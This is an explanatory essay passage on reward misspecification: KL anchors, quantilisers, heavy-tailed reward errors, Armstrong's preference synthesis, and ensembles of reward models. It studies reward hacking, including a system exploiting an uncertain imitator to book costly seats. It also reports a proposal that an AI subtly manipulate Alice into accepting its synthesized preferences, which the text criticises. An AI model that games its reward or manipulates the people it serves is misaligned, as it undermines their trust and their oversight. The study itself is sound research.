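π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/κ)

This is Boltzmann rationality with beta equal to 1/κ, multiplied by the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in 1,000 times, and that answer's reward is 10 points higher than every other answer's. The new policy gives that answer 0.7% of the time with κ at 5, 13% with κ at 2, and 96% with κ at 1. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 would give it at most 1% of the time.

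Some simpler methods add an action's reward to the logarithm of its probability under imitation, then take the action with the highest total. *When to use quantilization* points out that these methods tend to settle on a single action, so their hidden losses have no limit.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty depends on an average over the policy's answers, so a policy can make a very rare answer vastly more likely and incur only a small penalty, as long as it still gives that answer only occasionally. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty ineffective when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

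For example, suppose a reward model wrongly gives a million points to a useless answer that the reference policy produces once in a trillion times. A policy that gives this answer once in 1,000 times, and otherwise copies the reference policy, gains 1,000 points on average. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.03. The policy earns a large reward for a small change that doesn't benefit people. If the reward model also gives 100 million points to an answer 10,000 times rarer, a policy can gain ten times as much, with an even smaller KL penalty, by giving that answer once in 10,000 times.

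With light tails this doesn't work. If an error of M points has probability of about exp(−M), a policy that gives the faulty answer with probability ε gains about εM points. Its KL divergence is also about εM, so a κ of 1 cancels the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can make the true value as high as we like. They also measured existing reward models and found their tails consistent with light-tailed errors. The danger is therefore greater for future rewards, which may come from other sources.

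### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Penalising rare behaviour more severely can also make an anchor more reliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a method of this kind by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations that the reference policy reaches, but can differ without limit elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns.

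Their method maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty:

σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and χ² measures how much the new policy changes how often each state is reached and each action is taken there. χ² grows with the square of each change in frequency, so rare behaviour counts for much more than in the KL divergence. In the example of the million-point answer, √χ² is about 1,000, while the KL divergence is 0.03. The penalty shrinks as r increases, because the policy needs less restraint when the proxy is better.

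Liu, Sun and Zheng optimise for the worst of all the rewards that have this correlation with the proxy. If we rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, their guarantee is:

true gain over the reference policy ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward. If r is 0.6, P is 2 and χ² is 5, the true gain is at least 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. If χ² is 13 instead, the lower limit falls to −1.2, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The guarantee applies only if the new policy does nothing the reference policy would never do, because the correlation doesn't cover such behaviour.

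In five simulated environments designed to show reward hacking, the new method got better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as we would expect, because it optimises for the worst case directly. It also got higher average rewards and more consistent results across a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence in its favour. But someone still has to choose r without seeing the true reward, and a designer who overestimates r gets a penalty that is too weak.

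### When the imitator is itself unsure

The reference policy is only a model of what people do, and in unfamiliar situations its predictions are guesses. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable system can exploit these guesses.

Suppose Alice's travel agent has never had to book during an airline strike. The imitator assigns a 1% probability to the agent always booking the most expensive seat in a strike, though the agent never would. Booking that seat once then adds only ln(100), or about 4.6, to the system's KL divergence. Worse, if the imitator treats the system's own bookings as evidence of how the agent behaves, that probability rises to almost 1. From then on, the system can book such seats while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence.

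Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Bayesian imitators. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, although they considered the systems of the time too weak to show it fully. They propose a stricter anchor that excludes any action the demonstrator might not take, rather than only unlikely ones. In the example, the system couldn't book the most expensive seat, because the agent would not book it under most of the imitator's hypotheses. However, the stricter anchor also limits what the system can do in unfamiliar situations, where people may most want help.

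### Can an early anchor make later training worse?

Sahoo and colleagues claim that a strong anchor in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of AI-generated preferences between answers, using three anchor strengths (0.31, 1 and 2.38). They then trained each version further against a proxy reward, the average score of three learned reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. They measured hacking by adding up the periods when the rescaled proxy reward exceeded accuracy. The result was 31.1 with the weakest anchor, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

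This is weak evidence. With only three settings, the results would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. The researchers also used a stronger penalty in the later stage for the models that had a stronger anchor in the first, so we can't tell which stage made the difference. By their measure, accuracy was ahead of the proxy for most of training, and their total leaves out those periods.

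The data also don't fit the researchers' explanation that a strong anchor makes a model's answers less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training examples. All three versions gave about equally varied answers before the later stage, and the most strongly anchored version's answers were the closest to those examples. The paper's proof also contradicts the explanation, because it shows that a stronger anchor makes answers more varied.

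### What the anchor costs

An anchor limits how far a system can improve on people. If people take some brilliant action once in a million times, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000 times, and it never takes an action that people never take. This limit may be acceptable when doing somewhat better than people is enough. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues list "mild optimization" as a research goal because they want systems that stop once they have largely achieved a goal instead of searching for the highest possible score. They also list the imitation of people doing difficult tasks as an unsolved problem, so a good anchor may not exist for the tasks with the highest stakes.

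The anchor also preserves people's faults. Suppose Alice wants toast but eats cake on nine mornings out of ten, and the robot has a reward that correctly favours toast. A quantiliser with q at 0.5 still serves cake 80% of the time, because toast makes up only a fifth of the half of her breakfasts that the reward ranks highest. With q at 0.1, it serves toast every day. But if Alice said "toast" only to impress her friends, the reward is wrong, and q at 0.5 gives her more of the breakfasts she wants because it stays closer to her habits. Whoever chooses q has to decide how much to trust what Alice says she wants when it conflicts with what she usually eats.

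## Building an objective out of partial and contradictory preferences

Alice may not really want either toast or cake. She likes the taste of cake, wants to be healthier, cares what her friends think, and sometimes wishes she cared less. If she has only partial preferences like these, there is no complete reward function for the robot to find, so somebody has to build one.

People's wishes change during the day, depend on how someone phrases a question, contradict one another, and don't cover most of the situations that could arise. *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that some human failings, such as procrastination, don't easily fit a model of true preferences plus noise. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, so observing behaviour can't determine which reward is correct. A method that assumes one hidden reward will still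 produce an answer, but its formula will resolve Alice's contradictions in a way nobody chose. It seems better to openly choose a rule for resolving them and to let her opinions about her own preferences influence it.

### Armstrong's agenda

Stuart Armstrong set out a procedure of this kind in a 2019 research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis. The result is a utility function, which does the same job here as a reward function.

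Armstrong builds the objective from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within a person's own mental model, between two versions of a situation that differ in one respect. "I don't want to walk down that alley, because I might get mugged" is one example. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong deliberately makes the normative assumption that these mental comparisons count as preferences. This assumption avoids the problem of the anti-rational Alice because it uses what happens in her head as well as what she does.

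Asking people questions to find their partial preferences can create preferences they didn't have before. Armstrong therefore uses only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't take people far from their present state of mind. He gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what we should do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may no longer apply.

The AI also has to work out what a person's concepts refer to by looking at the qualities usually associated with them. People who want "natural" food, for example, often assume that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Those qualities may still make sense in a future where nobody can say which foods are natural. If a preference rests on a false belief, the AI looks for the underlying wish. Someone who wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected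 wants happiness and respect. If dating that person would bring neither, the AI should steer them away.

Next, the AI groups similar preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The AI then puts the groups on a common scale and adds them according to their weights. Armstrong expects this to produce compromises, because preferences are rarely complete opposites. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

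People also have preferences about their preferences, or meta-preferences, which raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. Suppose Alice's liking for the taste of cake has a weight of 8, and her wish for a healthy breakfast, which favors toast, has a weight of 6. If she also wishes, with a weight of 3, that taste mattered less to her, the weight on taste falls to 5 and she gets toast. A weak meta-preference doesn't have to outweigh a strong ordinary preference, so if this one had a weight of only 1, the weight on taste would fall to 7 and she would still get cake.

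The process starts with preferences about the synthesis itself, such as a philosopher's wish to give simple principles more weight, and uses them to adjust the method. It then combines the other meta-preferences, reweights the ordinary preferences, and combines them last. Preferences that refer to themselves don't fit this order. For example, "all simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference. Armstrong leaves self-referential preferences as an open problem.

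### Sorting bleggs and rubes

Armstrong applies the procedure to an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019). The robot stands in a room with bins and a conveyor belt, which carries blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") through the room and out the other side. Sloppy training has left the robot with these preferences:

| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
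|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Correct bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
| Staying put on the belt over moving one step towards the exit | 1 | 1 |

The weights are averages, because the robot gives slightly different answers when the question changes. They are also inconsistent, because if the correct bin is 12 points better than the floor and the floor is 12 points better than the wrong bin, the correct bin should be 24 points better than the wrong bin, but the weight is 20.

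Armstrong first tried turning each preference into scores and adding them up, but *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. Suppose Alice prefers toast to both pasta and cake, and prefers pasta to cake, porridge and cereal, all equally strongly. If each comparison gives half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser, toast and pasta both score 1, even though she prefers toast to pasta. If she also prefers pasta to muesli, pasta scores higher than toast.

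The replacement rule treats each weight w as the ideal gap in utility between the two options. It then finds the utilities that minimise the total of:

w × (w − actual gap)²

The weight appears twice because Armstrong assumes that people who prefer something strongly also care more about getting that comparison right. For rubes, let the floor be worth 0, the correct bin x and the wrong bin −x. The rule minimises:

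20(20 − 2x)² + 12(12 − x)² + 12(12 − x)²

The first term alone is smallest when x is 10, and the other two when x is 12. The sum of all three is smallest when x is 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60, so at this stage the robot gains 10.46 points for each rube in the correct bin and 8.60 for each blegg, and loses the same amount for each mistake.

The belt is a problem because the robot's preferences don't compare a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else, so the rule gives both groups of outcomes the same average utility. As a result, a blegg at the start of the belt is worth +2 and one that leaves the room is worth −2. Armstrong himself calls this odd, since the common-sense values would start at 0 and go down to −4.

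The robot's meta-preferences remove this oddity. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only the preferences about bins should matter. It cancels the two belt preferences, whose weights are 2 and 1. The second, with a weight of 1, is that rubes and bleggs should be treated symmetrically. It lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1, to 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs. Applying the rule again gives about 9.84 points for a rube and 9.22 for a blegg.

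Finally, the robot prefers that the synthesis reduce each weight by the amount its answers vary. On its own, this preference would give 9 points for a rube and 8.40 for a blegg. The final utility depends on how strongly the robot holds this preference compared with the weight the designer must choose for the default method.

In another variation, a second robot sorts objects in the same room. If we ask the first robot in advance, it doesn't mind which of them does the sorting. Halfway through, it cares more about its own score until it has caught up with the other robot. Armstrong represents this with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, and uses the robot's meta-preferences to decide whether its earlier or later opinion counts.

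The example shows that the arithmetic can turn contradictory preferences into one utility function, but not that anyone can find those preferences. Armstrong chose the weights, assumed that the robot's concepts already had clear meanings, and assumed that machine learning would recognise unimportant differences between answers. Small changes can also matter a lot. If the preference for the floor over the belt had a weight of 3 instead of 2, the meta-preference would not have removed all of it.

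The original preferences also don't determine what the robot should do with a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, treat it as partly a rube, or put it in a separate bin, and each would be a reasonable extension of those preferences. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong compares this problem to changes in physics. Relativity changed the concept of energy, but the new concept is clearly continuous with the old one. He wants AI systems to extend people's concepts in a similar way when the old ones break down.

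### Adequate rather than ideal

Armstrong wants an adequate utility function and thinks that looking for an elegant one could be dangerous, because it might mean sacrificing genuine preferences for a neat theory. Many of the choices in his procedure are arbitrary, but he hopes they won't matter much as long as every reasonable version of the procedure avoids disaster.

One protection is that the synthesis uses all of a person's preferences, including general ones. If some combination of wishes about pain and autonomy seemed to favour killing everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would count against it. He also thinks a rough approximation could be good enough. For example, an AI that knows people dislike pain might consider ending all human relationships, since they sometimes hurt. But almost nobody's partial preferences favour total loneliness, and a capable AI should see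 this as easily as we do.

The result isn't meant to be morally ideal either. If Alice is selfish, her utility function will be selfish, although it should not contain her factual mistakes. Armstrong chose a utility function as the final product because he expects it to remain stable when an AI modifies itself, and because it is easier to transfer between systems than other kinds of goal. He estimated a 10% or slightly higher chance that this approach would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

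### Blending simple values

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, arrives at a similar design by asking how a system could learn a final value, meaning something pursued for its own sake. Learning requires feedback based on some standard. If the system corrects a value against a further standard, that standard seems to be its real final value, and the system hasn't learned it.

Petersen answers that a final value can start out vague and become more specific. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge has always wanted to be happy, but he is badly wrong about what happiness involves and understands it better by the end. Petersen thinks this process depends on coherence, which means adjusting beliefs and goals until they fit together as well as possible. He compares it to planning tables at a wedding, where some guests get on and others don't, and no single guest determines the plan.

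He illustrates the problem with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two jobs on ten objectives. Petersen imagines a version with three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia wins 20 to 19 if we add the scores. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Petersen argues that people agonise over such choices because they believe one balance really is better for them. He concludes that the simpler values combine to form a further value, something like happiness.

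Petersen proposes building AI systems the same way. A system rewarded only for seeing smiles might fill the world with tiny smiling faces, so he would also reward it for laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion. These rewards could be combined in ways other than a weighted sum, for example with a steep penalty whenever one of them stays too low for too long. Balancing them all would be so complicated that the system might do better to look for whatever usually produces them together, which Petersen hopes would be happiness.

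He claims only that this might work. The main difficulty, which he calls the recipe problem, is knowing which simple values to use and how to mix them. Cooks improve a recipe by trial and error, but we might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent system. The argument from Raiffa's indecision is also weaker than it looks, since people may agonise either because they can't find the right answer or because there isn't one.

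### When no feedback is beyond correction

Both proposals start with something people have to trust, such as Armstrong's rule for combining preferences or Petersen's list of simple values. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski asks how a system could learn if any part of its instruction might be wrong.

Demski's main example is language. There are right and wrong ways to use English, but no perfect source on which is which. Most of what people write is correct, but it contains typos. Native speakers usually recognise mistakes, but not always. Grammar books contain useful rules, but these have exceptions that even linguists can't fully describe. Children still learn the language, and some learn to write better than their teachers. Demski thinks norms of behaviour are similar. He also regards them as the outcome of negotiation between people, so they need not maximise any set of values.

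A system that learns this way should treat each piece of feedback as evidence it can later overrule. No single remark from Alice is then decisive, as long as the robot has judged the strength of the evidence correctly.

Demski wants the system to learn that too. It might discover that his feedback is less reliable just before lunch, or that when people call something "weird" they sometimes mean "unusual" and sometimes mean "bad". But a system that learns how to interpret feedback needs a standard for judging its interpretations, and that standard could also be wrong. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes this as the original problem one level up. We have the system learn values because we can't specify them perfectly, but we can't perfectly specify how it should learn them either.

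His solution is to make every level open to correction. People can't give feedback at infinitely many levels, so one learner has to apply what it learns at each level to the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level. People should also be able to criticise how the system reached an answer, since a good answer can come from a bad process, such as manipulating the person who gives the feedback.

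Demski's first attempt adapts the quantiliser. In his version, other quantilisers choose the scores, the trusted behaviour to pick from and the fraction to keep, and the same process governs those quantilisers too. He presents this as a proof of concept and acknowledges serious gaps. A system that starts out badly might misinterpret the feedback meant to correct it, and people can't criticise a process they don't understand. He sees the work as groundwork for Armstrong's agenda, though he says Armstrong might disagree.

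### Can we trust the synthesis?

Charlie Steiner likes Armstrong's outline better than most proposals for learning values, but objects in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) that too many of its parts are designed by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features and rules that people could understand, and then larger models with more computing power did better without them. Steiner suspects the same could happen with values.

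He also thinks that much of the agenda's difficulty is hidden in its first step. To extract a partial preference, an AI needs to know which mental model a person is using, which requires understanding people roughly as they understand each other. An AI trained only to predict behaviour might describe people in terms of cells instead. That matters when circumstances change. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but an AI that had learned her preference as a description of her organs would try to preserve them.

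One reply to Steiner is that this is the ordinary problem of generalising from examples, which AI researchers have to solve anyway. A system could find every reasonable way of extending Alice's preferences, look for cases where the extensions give different results, and ask her about those. Steiner answers that people often give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases, and that predicting those answers accurately is different from improving on them. Choosing the right extension requires information that the examples don't contain.

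His objection to meta-preferences seems the most serious. People often state principles of reasoning that would be disastrous for an AI to follow, and Armstrong's procedure gives such principles power over everything below them. Armstrong can reply that weakly held principles have little effect, but people hold some bad principles strongly.

Another critic questioned the loneliness example, arguing that if the synthesis procedure is separate from the AI, the AI's intelligence can't improve the procedure. Armstrong clarified that the example is about approximating the ideal procedure. If that procedure is a good definition of what someone wants, a capable AI should be able to avoid obvious departures from it. On whether the definition is good, he pointed to the rest of the agenda, but agreed that it needs more research.

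Judging the result without circularity is hard, because we can judge it only by our own preferences, which it is supposed to include already. Armstrong answers that some of our concerns about the whole process don't fit into the synthesis, so we can use them as an outside check. He suggests testing the procedure in artificial environments where we know what to expect, and perhaps having a final judge who can reject the result.

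People may also reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects that if an AI tells Alice what she really prefers, she will almost certainly say no. He suggests involving her in the construction, which seems sensible, but also that we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her into accepting the result if we are confident it is safe. A reader objected that she would trust the AI even less if she found out. Manipulating her would also remove one of the few checks on a mistaken synthesis, since she might be right to refuse.

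### Values without a common scale

Even a trustworthy procedure might be designed to produce the wrong kind of result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale.

A standard argument in philosophy shows that some preferences don't fit a utility function. Suppose Raiffa is choosing between a job at Harvard and another job, and thinks neither is better. If the two jobs had equal utility, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But he might still feel unable to choose if Harvard offered him slightly more money. No utility function can represent this, because it has to rank one job above, below or equal to the other.

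We could represent Raiffa's preferences with several sets of weights, and say that one job is better only if it scores higher under every set. With Petersen's two sets of weights, Harvard leads by 6 under one and trails by 8 under the other. If we raise Harvard's comfort score from 8 to 9, it leads by 9 and trails by 5, so there is still no overall ranking. An assistant that represented Raiffa's preferences this way would tell him what each choice involved and leave the decision to him.

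The toy robot shows what happens when a procedure has to produce a single utility function. The robot had no preference between bleggs on the belt and bleggs elsewhere, but the rule assigned it one. The two options may have been incommensurable, or the robot might have formed a preference if someone had asked. The rule treats both cases the same way, so the finished function doesn't show which of its numbers came from the robot and which from the formula.

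Armstrong's agenda answers part of this criticism. Partial preferences include the mental model behind a choice, so they preserve more meaning than a ranking, and he wants the person's own trade-offs to determine how values combine. He could also reply that an AI has to act even when values conflict, and that its goals need to be stable. That is a reason to build an AI with a utility function, but it doesn't show that the function represents the person. One reader who agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary still doubted that it should produce a utility function.

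### If there is a true preference after all

Philosophers who believe in true or idealised preferences can accept that people's everyday wishes are messy. On their view, a person really wants what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Petersen notes that philosophers broadly agree on a method for this kind of reflection, wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. He thinks that applying it to human values would lead to something close to "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want with more knowledge and reflection.

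They could argue that Armstrong relies on true preferences without admitting it. He wants a utility function that is adequate and avoids disaster, but adequacy requires a standard. He also removes preferences that depend on false beliefs, which is a first step towards asking what a better-informed person would want. And something can exist even if it is hard to define. Demski's example helps them here, since correct English exists even though nobody can write down all its rules.

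Armstrong replies that no theory of true preferences comes with a reliable method for finding them, so it would be dangerous to build an AI on the assumption that there is something to discover. Someone who reflects for a very long time might drift into values that depend on accidents. If two equally careful periods of reflection led Alice to different conclusions, her idealised preference would depend on which one we chose. He also thinks the practical difference may be small at first, because the synthesis would respect the strong meta-preferences for reflection of people who care about it. Believers in a true morality could use the result of the synthesis as a starting point.

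The two views differ more over what a robot's uncertainty means. If Alice has a true preference, "toast has a 60% chance of being what she wants" is a claim that could be right or wrong, and more evidence should bring the robot closer to the answer. If she doesn't, the 60% can only describe what a chosen procedure would conclude about her, and a robot using a different procedure could reach a different answer without making a mistake.

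## Do the specifications fail together?

Alice's past bookings protect her from overnight flights only because they contain information that both of her objectives leave out. Adding a third objective that also left out this information would make the assistant more confident without helping it book better flights. Combining specifications therefore helps most when they fail in different cases.

### The hodge-podge proposal

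Nardo (2022), in *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, observes that most safety researchers expect one method to turn out to be right, even if nobody knows yet which. Nardo explores the alternative of applying every half-finished method at once.

In one example, an AI can act only by sending short text messages. It scores each possible message by the best available proxy for human values, adjusted to discourage large effects on the world. It then picks at random from the top-scoring 1%, as a quantiliser does, while people inspect simplified versions of its neural networks. Nardo suspects this combination would be safer than any of its parts alone, but leaves open whether it would be a better compromise between safety and usefulness.

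Nardo compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack has a hole all the way through only where the holes line up. If each of twenty methods independently misses half of all failures, about one failure in a million gets past all twenty.

Commenting on Nardo's post, the user johnswentworth replied that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons. Even a small overlap invalidates the calculation. Suppose 5% of failures are hard cases that defeat every method, and the methods fail independently on the rest. Each method can still miss half of all failures, as before, but at least one failure in 20 gets past all of them.

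Another commenter, DragonGod, answered that a well-constructed combination should have all the safety guarantees of its parts, so if any method works, a combination that includes it will work too. This is true if each method has a veto, but vetoes can also block good actions. If each of twenty methods wrongly blocks 5% of good actions, independently of the others, only 36% get through. It isn't true if the methods are averaged, because several mistaken ones can outweigh an accurate one. Nardo also suggests that tools that let people read or adjust an AI's internal state could be an exception, because they could make the combination less safe if the AI used them on itself.

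Charlie Steiner, who also criticised Armstrong's agenda, objected to the Swiss cheese analogy. He argued that the model describes a working system that needs protection from accidents, whereas a misaligned AI would not become aligned if we prevented every accident. He added that nobody designs a working fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that don't work. DragonGod replied that the proposal is for safeguarding systems whose goals may be imperfect, not for finding the right goal. By that distinction, Steiner's objection applies more to pooling evidence and adding objectives than to quantilisers and other anchors, which limit the damage from a bad goal.

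Two other comments concern how long the protection would last. The user beren expected success with near-term systems to look much like this, but didn't expect it to work against a system that had improved itself into a superintelligence. Chris_Leong wondered whether rare outcomes become almost certain if a system runs for long enough. They do if the risk stays constant. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a system that makes a million decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

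### How much another judge adds

To measure how far sources fail together, we can treat each one as a judge that scores the available options. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges a group is worth. Suppose there are J judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is:

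(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

The first term comes from the J individual errors and the second from the J(J − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Independent judges would have an average error with variance σ²/J, so the group is worth:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

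| Correlation | 2 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are exactly as useful as ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. If errors are less correlated between different kinds of specification, one of each kind could be as good as a large collection of the same kind.

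Correlation matters even when a system is searching for high scores. Suppose a language model writes K answers and we keep the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors follow a bell curve, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the average error. This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, because it doesn't affect which answer wins. With 100 answers and a variance of 1 for each judge, the limit is 3.0 points for one judge, 2.3 for ten judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.0 for ten independent judges. Adding more judges with a correlation of 0.5 could lower the limit only to 2.1.

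The effective number doesn't capture how often all the judges fail at once, because correlations between pairs don't determine that rate. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong in one case out of eight. Now suppose the first two are independent, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Every pair still has a correlation of zero, but all three are wrong in one case out of four. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 paper by Chen that makes the same point about language models. The rate of joint failure matters more than the effective number for preventing disasters.

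### What disagreement can't reveal

An obvious way to look for errors is to check where the judges disagree. To see why this finds only some of them, we can split each score into three parts:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

Individual errors push the scores apart. The shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the spread. Averaging does the reverse, since it reduces individual errors but leaves the shared error as it was. If the two kinds of error are independent, then:

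variance of the average error = shared variance + (individual variance)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × (individual variance)

The shared variance doesn't appear in the second formula. Suppose an overnight flight is worth 40 points to Alice, and three judges score it 69, 70 and 71. They hardly disagree, but their average is 30 points too high. If they had scored it 20, 40 and 60, they would have disagreed widely, but their average would have been right.

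Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can find the shared error. If we raise the assumed true quality of an answer and lower every judge's assumed error by the same amount, the scores stay the same. Scores of 69, 70 and 71 fit a flight worth 70 points with no shared error just as well as a flight worth 40 points with a shared error of 30. To choose between these explanations, we need outside evidence about the flight or further assumptions about the errors.

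The simplest shared error is an omission. If every candidate objective gives a feature a weight of zero, every weighted sum of them does too. Other rules don't help, because they also work from the candidates' scores. If a day flight and an overnight flight take equally long but the overnight flight is a dollar cheaper, the overnight flight scores higher on both of Alice's objectives. The sum, the Borda count, Nash bargaining, maximin and minimax regret will all prefer it, and the assistant will see no disagreement to suggest that anything is wrong.

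Disagreement is still useful for finding individual errors. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the influence of a reward wherever an agent's estimates of value disagree or simulated human raters give different scores. Singha reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking than with standard methods. But the method assumes that the error in the reward can be large only where disagreement is high, so it can miss a large error that the estimates and raters share.

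Real reward models may not meet that assumption. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Using that disagreement to choose which examples to ask people about worked no better than choosing at random.

Outside evidence has its own errors. If we use another model's score as a substitute for true quality, we subtract the same noisy number from every judge's score, and the noise then looks exactly like an error that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab use two substitutes whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They measure the judges' errors against each substitute separately, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The substitutes' errors cancel out of this covariance on average.

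They consider this most credible when the two substitutes work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a learned judge. Two learned judges from different model families were less promising. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which had no exact checker.

### Ensembles of reward models

Much of the practical evidence comes from ensembles of reward models, each trained to predict which answers people prefer. An ensemble should make overoptimisation harder, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one model still has to score well with the others.

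Coste and colleagues (2023) showed that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they don't eliminate it. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary of the Eisenstein study, ensembles were more useful when their members already differed before being trained on preferences, but all members shared some errors. Ramé and colleagues (2024) proposed weight averaging, which merges the parameters of several reward models into one model. This takes less computation than running all of them each time.

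Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compare these approaches with their own method. They make several copies of part of a language model, let the copies specialise while the model learns from human preferences, and then merge them into a single reward model. They trained a small language model for 3,000 steps against this reward model, and compared the results with three alternatives:

- a single ordinary reward model
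- four reward models trained from different random starting points, combined by their average, their lowest score or an average that penalises disagreement
- a weight-averaged model made from three reward models trained at different speeds

A larger reward model scored the results as a stand-in for human judgement. With the single reward model, these scores rose early in training and then collapsed, while the training reward tended to keep rising. The new method's two best versions generally scored higher than the ensembles and the weight-averaged model, although their scores also peaked and then fell.

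On a separate test of predicting which of two answers people found more helpful, the single model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The three ensembles were right between 54.6% and 55.0% of the time, so the choice of combining rule hardly mattered. The best version of the new method reached 57.6%.

The larger model that judged the training runs had learned from the same preference data as the other reward models. If the people who supplied that data favoured long or flattering answers for the wrong reasons, the models could all learn this error, and the larger model could reward it. The experiment shows that merging and ensembles reduce errors specific to one model, but it can't measure how much shared error remains.

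Afrin and Shihab avoided this problem in one test by using mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and five judges chose among them. The researchers tried all 31 possible combinations of judges. On average, all five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. They also overstated the quality of the chosen answers by less than a single judge did.

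More sophisticated rules for combining the five judges were not clearly better than a plain average. On the 120 test problems, the average picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and the other rules ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer to pick, so every rule missed most of the problems it could have got right. The test was small, and only 3% of the answers the model wrote were correct.

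In another of their tests, four judges had an effective number of about 1.5. This figure is uncertain because the researchers measured errors against one other learned judge. It is too low if that judge's scores were noisy, and too high if that judge made the same mistakes as the four.

### When averaging works, and how fast

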